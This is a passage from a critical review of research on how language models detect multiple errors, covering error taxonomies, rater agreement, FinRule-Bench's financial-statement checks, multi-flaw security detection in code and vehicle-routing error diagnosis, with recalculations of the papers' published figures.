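| Inconsistent verdict | The verdict or its stated grounds contradict the trace | 64% | 59% |

The dashes mark two classes that Hu and colleagues left out because the language-model checks for them were too unreliable. At least 64% of correct verdicts came with a flagged flaw, since that many failed the consistency check. The abstract cites about 60% from a manual audit of ordinary written explanations, but no number in the paper's breakdown of that audit matches it. The audit found unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model.

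Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Luck probably explains part of this. In the manual audit, four models were right about only 46% to 60% of functions, half of which were vulnerable and half repaired. They also called both versions of the same function vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs, which guarantees one right verdict per pair whatever the reasoning. The table is also evidence against treating these classes as causes of wrong verdicts, because scope errors are no more common with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Some scope errors may simply be mistakes in filling in the form.

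To test whether the eight classes cover the errors that models make, the researchers sampled 3,000 forms from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B. Three judge models listed the flaws in their own words, without seeing the classes. They produced 324 different labels with 41,365 occurrences, and all but 21 occurrences fitted one of the eight classes, which shows that the classes are broad. The listed flaws may not all be real, because no person checked them and the judges disagreed widely about how many there were. One judge listed about 20,900 flaws, while the others listed about 10,100 and 10,300. Their counts of inconsistent verdicts ranged from 152 to 2,205.

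The researchers also seeded errors in forms written by Claude Sonnet 5. Their program-based checks caught every seeded state transition error and inconsistent verdict, but only 53% to 68% of the scope errors, depending on the type of flaw. These results are better evidence than the judges' lists, though a program may catch seeded errors more easily than ones a model makes on its own.

Yan and colleagues also looked for causes by having GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in the 100 lowest-scoring cases of each of six models. They grouped its descriptions into seven classes. The most common was failing to use details about the patient, at 35 to 48 cases per model, while invented facts accounted for at most six. For two models, the classes add up to 123 and 133 cases out of 100, so either some cases have several labels or the counts are wrong. The lowest-scoring cases may fail for different reasons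 than ordinary ones.

### Whether raters agree on the labels

Two people can agree on most labels because most labels rarely apply. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. A κ of 0 means raters do no better than chance, and 1 means they always agree. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 error labels applied to the work of AI agents. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but κ was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.54).

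Clear definitions can improve agreement between annotators. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students sorted errors in answers about Vietnamese law into nine classes and reached a κ of 0.72 before discussing their differences. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), κ was only 0.41 on 13 error types, so the researchers used the types only descriptively. They blamed guidelines that left too much to the annotators' judgment, such as whether an answer was invented or was the wrong item from the right category. Readers also need to know what the raters were deciding. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.78 for a dataset with 14 classes of faulty prompt, but this measures agreement on whether each entry was acceptable, which is easier to decide than its class.

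The most common failure in an error taxonomy can depend on the order in which the classes are tested. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for causes in 1,546 wrong answers from twelve models, in a study of mathematical reasoning in eleven languages. One class, "collapse", covers answers that mention a necessary part of the problem and then drop or misuse it. Another, "drift", covers answers that start well but make an error in a later step that spreads. Half of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence for more than one class, nearly always these two. Beesetty's program tested for collapse first and stopped at the first match, so collapse was the most common failure in every model. When the program tested for drift first, drift was the most common in eleven of the twelve. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from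 26.4% to 76.4%.

Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the answers. They almost always agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.93), but their agreement on whether a wrong answer showed collapse was barely better than chance (κ = 0.09). People could identify collapse fairly consistently in the clear cases, on which a second group of native speakers agreed with the first (κ = 0.66). The main problem was the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from κ = 0.15 to κ = 0.64.

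Translation errors in the test also caused some of the disagreement. The Bengali and Chinese versions of one pair of problems lacked a necessary clause, so a model could solve the problem as written and still appear to have dropped part of it. Claude Sonnet 5 had reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group, but only 1.17 times as often once Beesetty excluded that pair.

Even when people agree closely on labels, a model may not apply them well. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, studied whether compressing a model changes how it reasons. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six classes with a κ of 0.91, differing only on whether right answers showed enough of their reasoning. But when two judge models labelled 600 other outputs, they agreed on 90.3% of those in the "no failure" class and on none of the 36 in "confidence snowballing", where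 one early error spreads through otherwise correct steps. The paper's finding that compression nearly eliminated snowballing in the smallest model therefore depends on a label that the judges could not reproduce.

Broad error classes may be more reliable than narrow ones when a model does the labelling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models sometimes identified the broad classes in transcripts of debates between agents but did especially badly on the narrow ones, which require attributing a failure to a particular turn.

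### Whether a general taxonomy can register omissions

A taxonomy built from wrong answers to questions may not suit a task in which the model has to find every error. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest such taxonomy. ErrorMap derives classes from any set of wrong answers, and ErrorAtlas is the list of 17 classes it produced from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets.

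For each wrong answer, a judge model lists what a correct answer needs and checks whether the answer contains each element. It then names the first major error. A model groups these names into classes and assigns each answer to one class.

Omissions are the largest class of errors in ErrorAtlas, where "Missing Required Element" accounts for 15.6% of the errors. In one example, a model had to find every triple of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. It found all three arrangements of 1, 10 and 10 in its working but gave only one as its final answer.

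However, the method cannot show how much is missing. The ledger report would get a single label for its first major error, and its other errors would not be counted. ErrorMap would also skip many incomplete reports, because it examines only answers that a test has scored as wrong. A yes/no test would score the ledger report as right. For tests with graded scores, the cut-off appears to be about 70% of the maximum, so a report that finds four of five violations could count as a success.

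Two of the 17 classes directly concern checking. "Error Detection Failure" accounts for 0.7% of errors and "False Positive Detection" for 1.0%. These low figures are weak evidence of how well models check documents, because few of the 35 datasets involve looking for mistakes. Neither class reappeared when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the process. A run with a larger sample and different wording recovered only the other 15 classes, and a run with a smaller sample and another model also produced neither.

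Their other checks are fairly lenient. A second model preferred the assigned class to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time, but a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Distinguishing "Missing Required Element" from "Incomplete Reasoning" would be a harder test. When the researchers reworded the prompt for the first step and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 25% of the pairs named different errors.

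The judge already records whether each required element is present, but the taxonomy uses only the name of the first major error. Counting the absent elements as well would make the method much more useful for measuring completeness, because it would give a recall figure alongside the error class.

### When a taxonomy only renames the score

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes observed errors, the classes researchers choose for them, the hidden failure modes those classes approximate, and the interventions that might help. Classifying an error doesn't reveal its hidden cause or a remedy.

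Some classes in an error taxonomy add no information beyond the score. The share of complete reports is the same as the exact-match rate. If every input has one violation and the model can only answer yes or no, "complete" and "everything missed" are the same as hits and misses. "Error Detection Failure" also adds nothing on a test of error detection, because it describes every miss.

A taxonomy adds information when two models with the same score can have different error profiles and the difference changes what someone should do next. Models A and B meet this condition, because a program that finds repeated receipts would repair one and barely help the other. A proposed cause should also predict something the researcher has not yet observed. Labelling every partial report "stopped early" predicts nothing, because the only evidence for the label is the missing violations. In the ledger example,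 stopping partway through reading cannot explain why the model missed the total in record 7, because it reported something in record 8. It could explain the missed July date in record 9, which a researcher could test by moving record 9 to the top of the table.

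## FinRule-Bench: from checking one rule to diagnosing several violations

A model that can check one rule may still fail to list every rule that a document breaks. Malarkkan and colleagues built FinRule-Bench to measure this difference with three increasingly difficult tasks on company accounts. In their headline results from March 2026, GPT-4o correctly decided whether a statement had any violation in 71.3% of cases, but got the full diagnosis right in only 23.4%. They attribute the gap mainly to violations that models miss or misplace. Their detailed tables suggest that false findings matter at least as much, because the models flagged most clean statements and often listed rules that a statement had not broken.

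### Statements, rules and seeded errors

The collection contains 1,117 financial statements, mostly from annual reports that American companies filed in 2024. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images, helped turn the filings into plain-text tables. Malarkkan and colleagues call each company's whole statement a record.

| Statement | Clean | Rules | With one seeded violation | For the joint task | Example of a rule |
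|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | 212 | 5 | 1,060 | 100 | Assets equal liabilities plus equity |
| Cash flow statement | 318 | 3 | 954 | 100 | No figure for cash flow per share |
| Statement of equity | 287 | 3 | 871 | 100 | Net income goes into retained earnings |
| Income statement | 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 100 | Earnings per share appear on the statement |

The 16 rules come from American accounting standards. None of them requires comparing two types of statement, which auditors also have to do, for example by checking the cash on a balance sheet against the cash in a cash flow statement.

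Each rule has a validator, which is easy to program for rules about sums but hard for some others. For example, one rule requires the income statement to show a material gain from outside the main business on its own line. A program cannot judge what is material from the table alone, so this rule's validator probably checks something simpler, such as the wording of a label.

To seed a violation, a program makes one small edit to a clean statement. It changes a number to break an arithmetic rule, and it deletes, renames or moves a line to break a rule about presentation. The validator must accept the statement before the edit and reject it afterwards. For the joint task, the program makes several edits in turn and runs all the validators again. If an edit accidentally breaks an extra rule, the program makes another edit to fix it. The answer key comes from the validators' results on the finished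 statement, not from a log of the edits.

Two annotators with experience in finance checked 15% of the altered statements and agreed closely (κ of 0.93 and 0.95 in two samples). However, they knew which violation the program had seeded and were told not to look for others. Their agreement is good evidence that the seeded violations are real, but it doesn't show that the answer key includes every violation.

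### Three tasks and one strict condition

In **rule verification**, the model receives a statement and one rule and decides whether the statement complies. In **rule identification**, the statement breaks exactly one of several rules, and the model must name that rule. In **joint rule diagnosis**, the statement may break any number of rules, and the model must decide whether there is a violation and then list every broken rule.

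The joint task has a formal success condition. For a statement *T* and a rule *r*, the validator v_r(*T*) returns true if *T* satisfies *r*. The set of broken rules is V(*T*) = {*r* : v_r(*T*) = false}. A diagnosis is correct only if it meets both of these requirements:

1. The model answers "yes" when V(*T*) contains at least one rule and "no" when it is empty.
2. For every row of the statement, the rules that the model lists as broken are exactly those that the validators attribute to that row.

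This applies exact match to every row, and a clean statement counts as correct if the model answers "no". However, the published prompts show that the experiments did not apply the part about rows.

### Prompts with causes and counterfactuals

Malarkkan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or 2025, with three styles of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contains the instructions, the rules and the statement. The few-shot prompt adds a fixed set of solved examples. The third style adds to each example the cause of its answer and a counterfactual, which is a small change that would reverse the answer.

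One example for rule verification uses figures from Mastercard's 2023 balance sheet, in millions of dollars. Assets of 42,448 equal the sum of liabilities of 35,451, equity of 6,975 and mezzanine equity of 22, a category between debt and ordinary equity. The stated cause is that the two sides are equal, and the counterfactual is that assets of 42,449 would break the rule. In a second example, assets of 42,500 violate the rule, and the explanation is that changing the figure to 42,448 would fix the violation.

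An example balance sheet for the joint task labels its cash "Funds and funds equivalents" and its retained earnings "Accumulated profits". Each label breaks a different rule, and the example's answer lists both rule codes. The example then explains that renaming each line would fix the violation.

In the experiments, this method only changed the examples. According to the abstract, it enforces consistency between decisions, explanations and counterfactual judgements, but Malarkkan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that it does not. The models answered with a letter or a list of rule codes, so they gave no explanations to compare with their decisions.

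The longer examples can also more than double the number of tokens (units of text) that a model processes. On rule verification, Llama 3.3 used 3.6 million tokens with ordinary examples and 8.5 million with causal ones, while its score went from 69.2% to 68.1%.

### The headline results

These are the headline scores with zero-shot prompts, plus the exact-match rate with causal examples:

| Model | Verification | Identification | Detection in joint task | Exact match | Exact match, causal examples |
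|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 59.2% | 71.3% | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 54.7% | 69.5% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.4% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 55.3% | 49.6% | 61.9% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

When models checked a single rule, the best headline score for any model and prompt was 73.8%. A program that always gave the more common answer would average about 79%. This baseline can be worked out from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together determine how common each answer is. They imply that the more common answer was correct in about 83% of verification cases for statements with five rules and 75% for those with three. The scores therefore don't support Malarkkan and colleagues' conclusion that checking a single rule is largely within reach of modern models.

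The detailed results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 cover 36 combinations of model, statement type and prompt. Only one of these, GPT-4o on balance sheets with causal examples, scored higher (88.4%) than always giving the same answer would. The equivalent table for Gemini 2.0 Flash contains errors. For statements of equity, it lists 10.5% accuracy, 70.5% precision and 71.4% recall, a combination that no set of answers could produce.

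Identification scores vary widely by statement. With zero-shot prompts, the four models named the broken rule in 81% to 94% of cases on cash flow statements, but only 33% to 41% on statements of equity. Both types of statement have three rules, so a random choice would be right 33% of the time. The prompt may have contributed to these failures. The published version asks the model to report all violated rules, as in the joint task, without saying that exactly one is broken, so a model that listed the right rule and one more may have scored zero.

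### Headline figures that differ from the detailed tables

For the joint task, the appendix gives results for each type of statement. There are 100 statements of each type, so the average of the four should equal the overall score. It often doesn't, as the exact-match rates show:

| Model | Zero-shot: headline | Zero-shot: average | Few-shot: headline | Few-shot: average | Causal: headline | Causal: average |
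|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 27.8% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 43.8% | 25.9% | 45.5% | 30.4% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2% | 28.0% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.7% | 22.0% | 18.1% | 15.5% | 21.5% | 18.3% |

Weighting the four types differently would not explain the gap. With zero-shot prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest exact-match rate for a single type was 26%, so no weighted average could be as low as 21.6%. Likewise, GPT-4o's lowest detection accuracy for a single type was 77%, above its headline figure of 71.3%.

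The two sets of figures support different conclusions. GPT-4o leads in the headline table, but Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it by 16 percentage points in the detailed ones. In the headline table, causal examples raise every model's exact-match rate. In the detailed tables, they raise GPT-4o's rate but lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does better with ordinary examples. With 400 statements, each average has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so some of the differences between prompts may be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o is too large to be.

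The detailed tables are probably more reliable because their figures are consistent with each other. For nearly every model and prompt, the accuracy, precision and recall correspond to whole numbers of statements and imply the same number of clean statements.

### Most clean statements raised a false alarm

On balance sheets with a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o had a detection accuracy of 77%, a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 96%. Only one set of counts out of 100 fits these figures closely:

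| | GPT-4o answers "yes" | GPT-4o answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 statements with violations | 77 | 3 |
| 20 clean statements | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4o wrongly flagged every clean balance sheet. Its accuracy was 77%, three points below the 80% it would have scored by answering "yes" for all 100 statements.

The same calculation gives 17 clean cash flow statements, 19 clean statements of equity and 22 clean income statements. Malarkkan and colleagues describe all 400 statements in the joint task as having multiple violations, but about 78 of them must have been clean. With zero-shot prompts, the models flagged this many of them:

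| Model | Balance sheets (of 20) | Cash flow (of 17) | Equity (of 19) | Income (of 22) | All (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 55 (71%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 60 (77%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 5 | 17 | 8 | 46 (59%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 20 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 54 (69%) |

GPT-4o's figure for equity could also be 19, because the count derived from its published accuracy differs by one statement from the count derived from its precision and recall. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to every balance sheet and every cash flow statement. Panda found the same tendency on company accounts, where most models flagged at least 95% of clean statements.

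Always answering "yes" would be 80.5% accurate across all four types. None of the headline detection scores reaches that level with any of the three prompts. In the detailed tables, the zero-shot averages are 82.3% for GPT-4o and 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, only slightly better than always answering "yes". It is therefore misleading to describe detection as the part of the task that models do well.

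The prompt may cause some of the false alarms. In the joint task, it requires total assets to equal liabilities plus equity and omits mezzanine equity. Mastercard's clean balance sheet is off by 22 under that rule, so a model that did the sum correctly would report a violation. The prompt also requires the exact label "Cash and cash equivalents", although the full list of rules allows "cash" as well. It requires the label "Retained earnings" too, while the rule in the full list covers only how companies present appropriations of those earnings.

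If the validators use the full list, a model can lose marks for following the prompt. If they use the prompt's rules, any statement that fails those rules should not be in the clean set. Running the released validators on the 20 clean balance sheets and comparing the results with the prompt could settle which they use.

### How many full diagnoses were correct

In the joint task, answering "no" counts as correct when a statement is clean, so a model that always answered "no" would get an exact-match rate of 19.5%. That is higher than the zero-shot headline scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash (15.2%) and Llama 3.3 (14.7%), and not much lower than GPT-4o's 23.4%.

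On statements of equity, Llama 3.3 with causal examples answered "no" to 17 of the 19 clean statements and to 67 of the 81 faulty ones. The 17 clean statements account for its entire exact-match rate of 17%, so it seems to have diagnosed none of the faulty statements correctly. Yet its rate is close to the 20% that GPT-4o scored on the same statements with a zero-shot prompt.

Removing the clean statements gives a better measure of completeness. With zero-shot prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed exactly the right rules for about 49% of the 322 faulty statements. The figure was about 27% for GPT-4o, 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 20% for Llama 3.3. These estimates assume that Malarkkan and colleagues gave credit for every clean statement in which a model found no violations, as their success condition requires.

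The statements also have fewer violations than the task description might suggest. The published recall figures imply 644 violations in the 322 faulty statements, an average of exactly two per statement for each of the four statement types. Most or all of the faulty statements therefore probably break two rules. FinRule-Bench can test whether a model continues after finding the first violation, but it provides little evidence about how models handle documents with five or ten.

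### Too many rules or too few

Malarkkan and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's joint diagnoses into classes for the prompt with causal examples:

| Statement | Correct | Wrong yes/no answer | Partial detection | Partial hallucination | Incorrect localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | 18% | 22% | 10% | 41% | 9% |
| Cash flow statement | 41% | 9% | 35% | 4% | 11% |
| Statement of equity | 29% | 19% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
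| Income statement | 20% | 18% | 22% | 31% | 9% |

FinRule-Bench does not define "partial hallucination", but the name suggests a report that contains at least one real violation and at least one false one. Some of these reports may also miss a violation, so the class is probably broader than strict over-reporting. It is the largest class of error on three of the four types of statement. The exception is cash flow statements, where partial detection is the largest.

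Many of the wrong yes/no answers were also false findings. GPT-4o flagged a clean statement in about 16 of the 22 on balance sheets, and in roughly two thirds across all four types.

Malarkkan and colleagues report exact-match rates of 24% for balance sheets and 33% for income statements, but the shares of correct diagnoses for the same model and prompt are 18% and 20%. The classes are therefore only a rough guide, but precision and recall support the same conclusion. GPT-4o missed about 185 of the 644 violations and listed about 200 rules that the statements had not broken.

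| Statement | Violations | Found | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | 160 | 106 | 54 | 73 |
| Cash flow statement | 166 | 109 | 57 | 5 |
| Statement of equity | 162 | 140 | 22 | 73 |
| Income statement | 156 | 105 | 51 | 52 |

The evidence of over-reporting is even clearer for zero-shot prompts. On balance sheets, GPT-4o missed about 25 of the 160 violations. Even if each miss was in a different balance sheet, GPT-4o listed every broken rule for at least 55 of the 80 faulty balance sheets. But it got an exact match on only 15, so for at least 40 it found every violation and added at least one false finding. By the same reasoning, it did this for at least 50 of the 81 faulty statements of equity.

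Malarkkan and colleagues conclude that failures in the joint task come mainly from incomplete coverage and misattribution. Incomplete coverage explains GPT-4o's failures on cash flow statements well, but over-reporting was its larger problem on balance sheets and statements of equity. The prompt's wording may have caused some of the false findings on balance sheets.

With causal examples instead of a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o reported fewer false findings on balance sheets but missed more violations. The number of rules it listed fell from about 275 to 178, while missed violations rose from about 25 to 54. Its exact-match rate still rose from 15% to 24% because of the drop in false findings. The example of a faulty balance sheet breaks exactly two rules, which is also the average in the test, so GPT-4o may have learned how many rules to list instead of how to check them. Using one example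 with one violation and another with four would help show which it learned.

Over-reporting also lowers some of the other scores only slightly. A program that listed all three rules for every statement of equity would have a pooled F1 of 70.1%, while GPT-4o scored between 73.4% and 74.7% across its three prompts.

### Which kinds of rule are hard

Malarkkan and colleagues write that arithmetic rules are consistently the easiest and that conditional and multi-section rules are the hardest. Their results vary too much between tasks to support this:

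| Kind of rule | Verification, zero-shot | Verification, causal | Identification, zero-shot | Identification, causal | Joint diagnosis (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (2 rules) | 91.6% | 75.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 54.5% |
| Structural (5) | 73.5% | 79.1% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 58.6% |
| Conditional (6) | 59.7% | 99.1% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 91.0% |
| Multi-section (3) | 91.6% | 79.0% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 59.1% |

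Conditional rules have by far the highest F1 in joint diagnosis, and arithmetic rules have the lowest. More frequent violations alone are unlikely to explain the high F1, since conditional and multi-section rules both have about 48 violations per rule in the joint task, yet their scores differ by 32 points.

Conditional rules were the hardest to verify with a zero-shot prompt, but they became the easiest once the prompt included causal examples. Ordinary examples had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 97.8%. The examples may have clarified rules that were hard to interpret from a short description, and they may also have shown the model which label or phrase the validator checks for.

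Models verified multi-section rules well but had trouble identifying them as the rules that were violated. A model might notice that an equity statement doesn't add up but attribute the problem to the rule about net income. The prompt for balance sheets may encourage a related mistake by telling models to check the rules in a fixed order. To show whether models make these mistakes, researchers would need to publish which wrong rules the models named.

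The small number of rules is another reason for caution. Only two are arithmetic, so one badly worded prompt could determine the result for that whole category. Scores for each of the 16 rules would be more informative than averages for each of the four categories.

### Whether the test measures location

Malarkkan and colleagues describe joint diagnosis as a test of whether a model can locate violations by record, but they use "record" in two ways. In the main text, a record is a company's whole statement. Each prompt contains only one statement, so a model that correctly names the broken rules automatically attributes them to the right record. In the formal definition, a record is a row of the statement, and the model must say which rows break which rules.

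The output format in the published prompts is only a list of rule codes, with no place for a row number. Malarkkan and colleagues also define exact match, in the notes to their results, as a strict match of violation codes. By the definitions used here, the joint task therefore tests detection and identification but not localisation. The class "incorrect localisation" can't refer to rows, and the paper doesn't explain what it covers.

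The omission matters most for arithmetic rules, because a failed sum, like the one in record 2 of the expense ledger, does not show which number is wrong.

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) scores this missing part of the task on a different kind of financial record. It has 2,250 artificial cases in which a payment may fail to match a company's books. A system has to name the cause and return the invoices, approvals, bank entries or other records that establish it. With a search method that follows the links between records, a language model named the right cause in 72.4% of cases. In 311 of 437 cases, however, it named the right cause but returned records that did not meet the test's evidence requirement. The search was partly responsible, since it retrieved only 77.7% of the required records on average. Each case has at most one cause, so the test cannot measure whether a model finds several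 violations.

### Later citations and newer models

Other researchers have cited FinRule-Bench mostly to show how their own tests differ. Ghawate classes it as a test of diagnostic reasoning about single financial statements, as opposed to a company's whole chain of transactions. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) lists FinRule-Bench's three tasks and notes that tests of this kind do not cover misleading narratives in company reports. Neither mentions the high false-alarm rate or the differences between the headline and detailed results.

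There seem to be no published FinRule-Bench results for models newer than the original four, and no corrected version of the tables. Malarkkan and colleagues released the data, validators and prompts, so a new run should be fairly easy. Whoever does it should first make the rules in the prompts match the validators. Otherwise, a newer model that applies the prompt more carefully could raise more false alarms on balance sheets such as Mastercard's.

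## What happens as the number of errors rises

The faulty statements in FinRule-Bench contain about two violations each, too few to show how well a model finds errors in a document that has many. Testing this requires varying the error density (the number of violations in one input) while keeping everything else the same. Two groups have tried this, one with security flaws in code and the other with mistakes in delivery-planning problems. In both cases, models from 2024 and 2025 usually found a smaller share of the errors when there were more of them. But neither group ruled out the possibility that the extra errors were also harder to find.

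### One, three, five or nine flaws in a file

*Beyond Single Bugs*, the December 2025 test of security checking, uses files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. The researchers took 1,000 files per language from a public collection of GitHub code. The model Qwen2.5-32B listed which of 25 common types of security flaw each file could plausibly contain, then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. Each tested model received the code with definitions of all 25 types and had to name every type present, but did not have to locate the flaws.

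Llama-3.3-70B, which did best overall of the five models, had these results on C:

| Flaws in the file | Recall | Average number found | Exact match | Exact match if finds were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 1.9 | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.7 | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% | 0.1% |

Precision was close to 100% at every density, so nearly all of Llama's failures were omissions.

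If Llama's recall had stayed at 94.4%, it would still have diagnosed only about 60% of the nine-flaw files completely. The actual figure was 5.1%, so most of the drop in exact match comes from the drop in recall. Two thirds of the drop in recall came between one flaw and three.

Llama found more flaws as the number rose, so it had no fixed limit of one or two. But at each step, the number it found rose by less than half as much as the number present. When the number present went from five to nine, Llama found about 1.5 more.

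### Misses that cluster in the same files

With nine flaws, Llama's exact-match rate was about 50 times what it would be if Llama found each flaw independently of the others. Its misses must therefore cluster, with nearly everything found in some files and much less in others. This clustering has to come from differences between files, or from something that makes Llama more likely to find one flaw in a file when it finds another. Unequal difficulty within a file cannot explain it, because that lowers the exact-match rate. If a model finds one flaw 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, it finds both in 27% of files, compared with 36% if it finds each 60% of the time.

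Llama missed at least one flaw in 95% of the files that contained nine. In those files, it found an average of 3.9 flaws and missed 5.1, so clustering does little to help a developer.

Some of the clustering may come from the answer key. The key lists the flaws that Qwen2.5-32B was told to insert, and *Beyond Single Bugs* describes no validator or human check to confirm that the model inserted them. If Qwen skipped several flaws in some files, every tested model would appear to miss the same flaws in those files. Qwen also has more chances to skip a flaw when asked for nine subtle changes at once than when asked for one.

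Qwen2.5-32B's results on C add to this suspicion. With one flaw per file, it missed the flaw in 30% of files. With three, it found an average of 0.71 flaws per file and had an exact match on 7.2% of files. The exact matches account for 0.22 of the 0.71, which leaves 0.49, so at most 49% of files can have had a partly correct report. It therefore found nothing in at least 44% of files. Two extra flaws should make it easier to find at least one, whatever the model does after its first find. The flaws in these files must have been harder to recognise than the single ones, or some of them were not there.

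### Python and other oddities in the results

Llama's recall depended heavily on the programming language:

| Language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws | Exact match with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94.4% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| JavaScript | 93.0% | 60.8% | 50.3% | 43.2% | 6.6% |
| C++ | 82.2% | 43.8% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 6.7% |
| Python | 51.1% | 40.1% | 50.6% | 59.4% | 18.9% |

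On C and JavaScript, recall fell for all five models each time the number of flaws rose. On Python, the four models with usable results had lower recall with three flaws than with one, but their recall recovered with five and nine. Llama had higher recall with nine flaws than with one. The paper suggests that several flaws together may trigger stronger associations in a model, or that models report flaws more freely when a Python file has many of them.

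A simpler explanation is that the dense Python files resemble each other. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues extended the test to 20,000 files, including clean ones, in *MultiVulnBench* (2026). They warn that at certain densities the flaws are too uniform in type, which inflates scores. If most nine-flaw Python files contained the same nine types, a model that tended to list those types would often be exactly right without reading the file closely. That would fit Llama's exact-match rate of 18.9%, compared with the 0.9% expected if it found each flaw independently. Gupta and colleagues do not name the affected densities or languages in their abstract, so this remains a guess.

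The fifth model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, has no usable Python results. Its Python figures are identical to its C figures in every column and at every density, so somebody probably copied the wrong rows.

The two accounts of the test also disagree. Gupta and colleagues report that exact match falls below 10% with nine flaws for every model and language, but the four usable Python results in the December tables are between 12.5% and 18.9% at that density. Gupta and colleagues also report that count error always grows with density, but in the December tables Llama's count error on Python fell from 0.49 with one flaw to 0.41 with nine. Mistral's JavaScript results are the same in both accounts, so the successor includes at least some of the December data. The Python results may have changed, or Gupta and colleagues may have overlooked them in the new abstract.

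Count error tells us almost nothing here beyond what recall does. With nine flaws in C, Llama's count error is 0.536 and its recall is 0.464, which add up to one, as in nearly every other row. The published formula would give an average shortfall of about 4.8 flaws, so the researchers must have divided by the number of flaws present. Since the models reported almost no flaws that weren't there, the share of flaws missing from the count is the same as the share the models missed. The rising count error on C is therefore not separate evidence that models misjudge how many flaws there are.

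Most rows show a precision of exactly 100% over about 1,000 files, which is surprising. GitHub code has security flaws of its own, and several of the 25 types overlap, so some reports outside the answer key would be normal. A scoring program that ignored types outside the key would produce these figures, and checking the models' raw answers could confirm or rule that out. Results on clean files would also help, but the December tables contain none.

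### Mistakes in delivery-planning problems

In a vehicle routing problem, a planner assigns deliveries to vehicles without exceeding limits on load, distance or time. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 could find mistakes in files describing such problems (*Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*). Some of the mistakes they planted were formatting errors, such as missing coordinates or a duplicated customer. Others made the problem impossible to solve, such as an order too large for any vehicle or a delivery window that closed before a vehicle could arrive. They defined these errors with explicit rules and put at most one at each location, so their answer key is probably more reliable than one that depends on a language model's rewriting.

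They varied the number of errors and the number of locations separately. The table gives the share of errors that GPT-4.1 found:

| Limits in the problem | 50 locations: 5 errors | 10 errors | 15 errors | 100 locations: 5 errors | 10 errors | 15 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load only | 97.0% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 82.3% |
| Load and delivery times | 79.0% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 62.3% |
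| Load, with deliveries before pick-ups | 82.0% | 78.5% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Average of seven problem types | 79.6% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 74.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |

The average leaves out an eighth type, the most complex, because one of its figures is unreliable. With 50 locations and ten errors, the paper gives a detection rate of 69.44% in this comparison and 30.56% everywhere else. Because the two add up to exactly 100%, the higher figure is probably the share of errors missed.

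Tripling the number of errors lowered average recall by 15 to 18 percentage points, while doubling the number of locations lowered it by only 3 to 6. As with Llama, the number of errors found still rose, from about 4 of 5 to 9 of 15.

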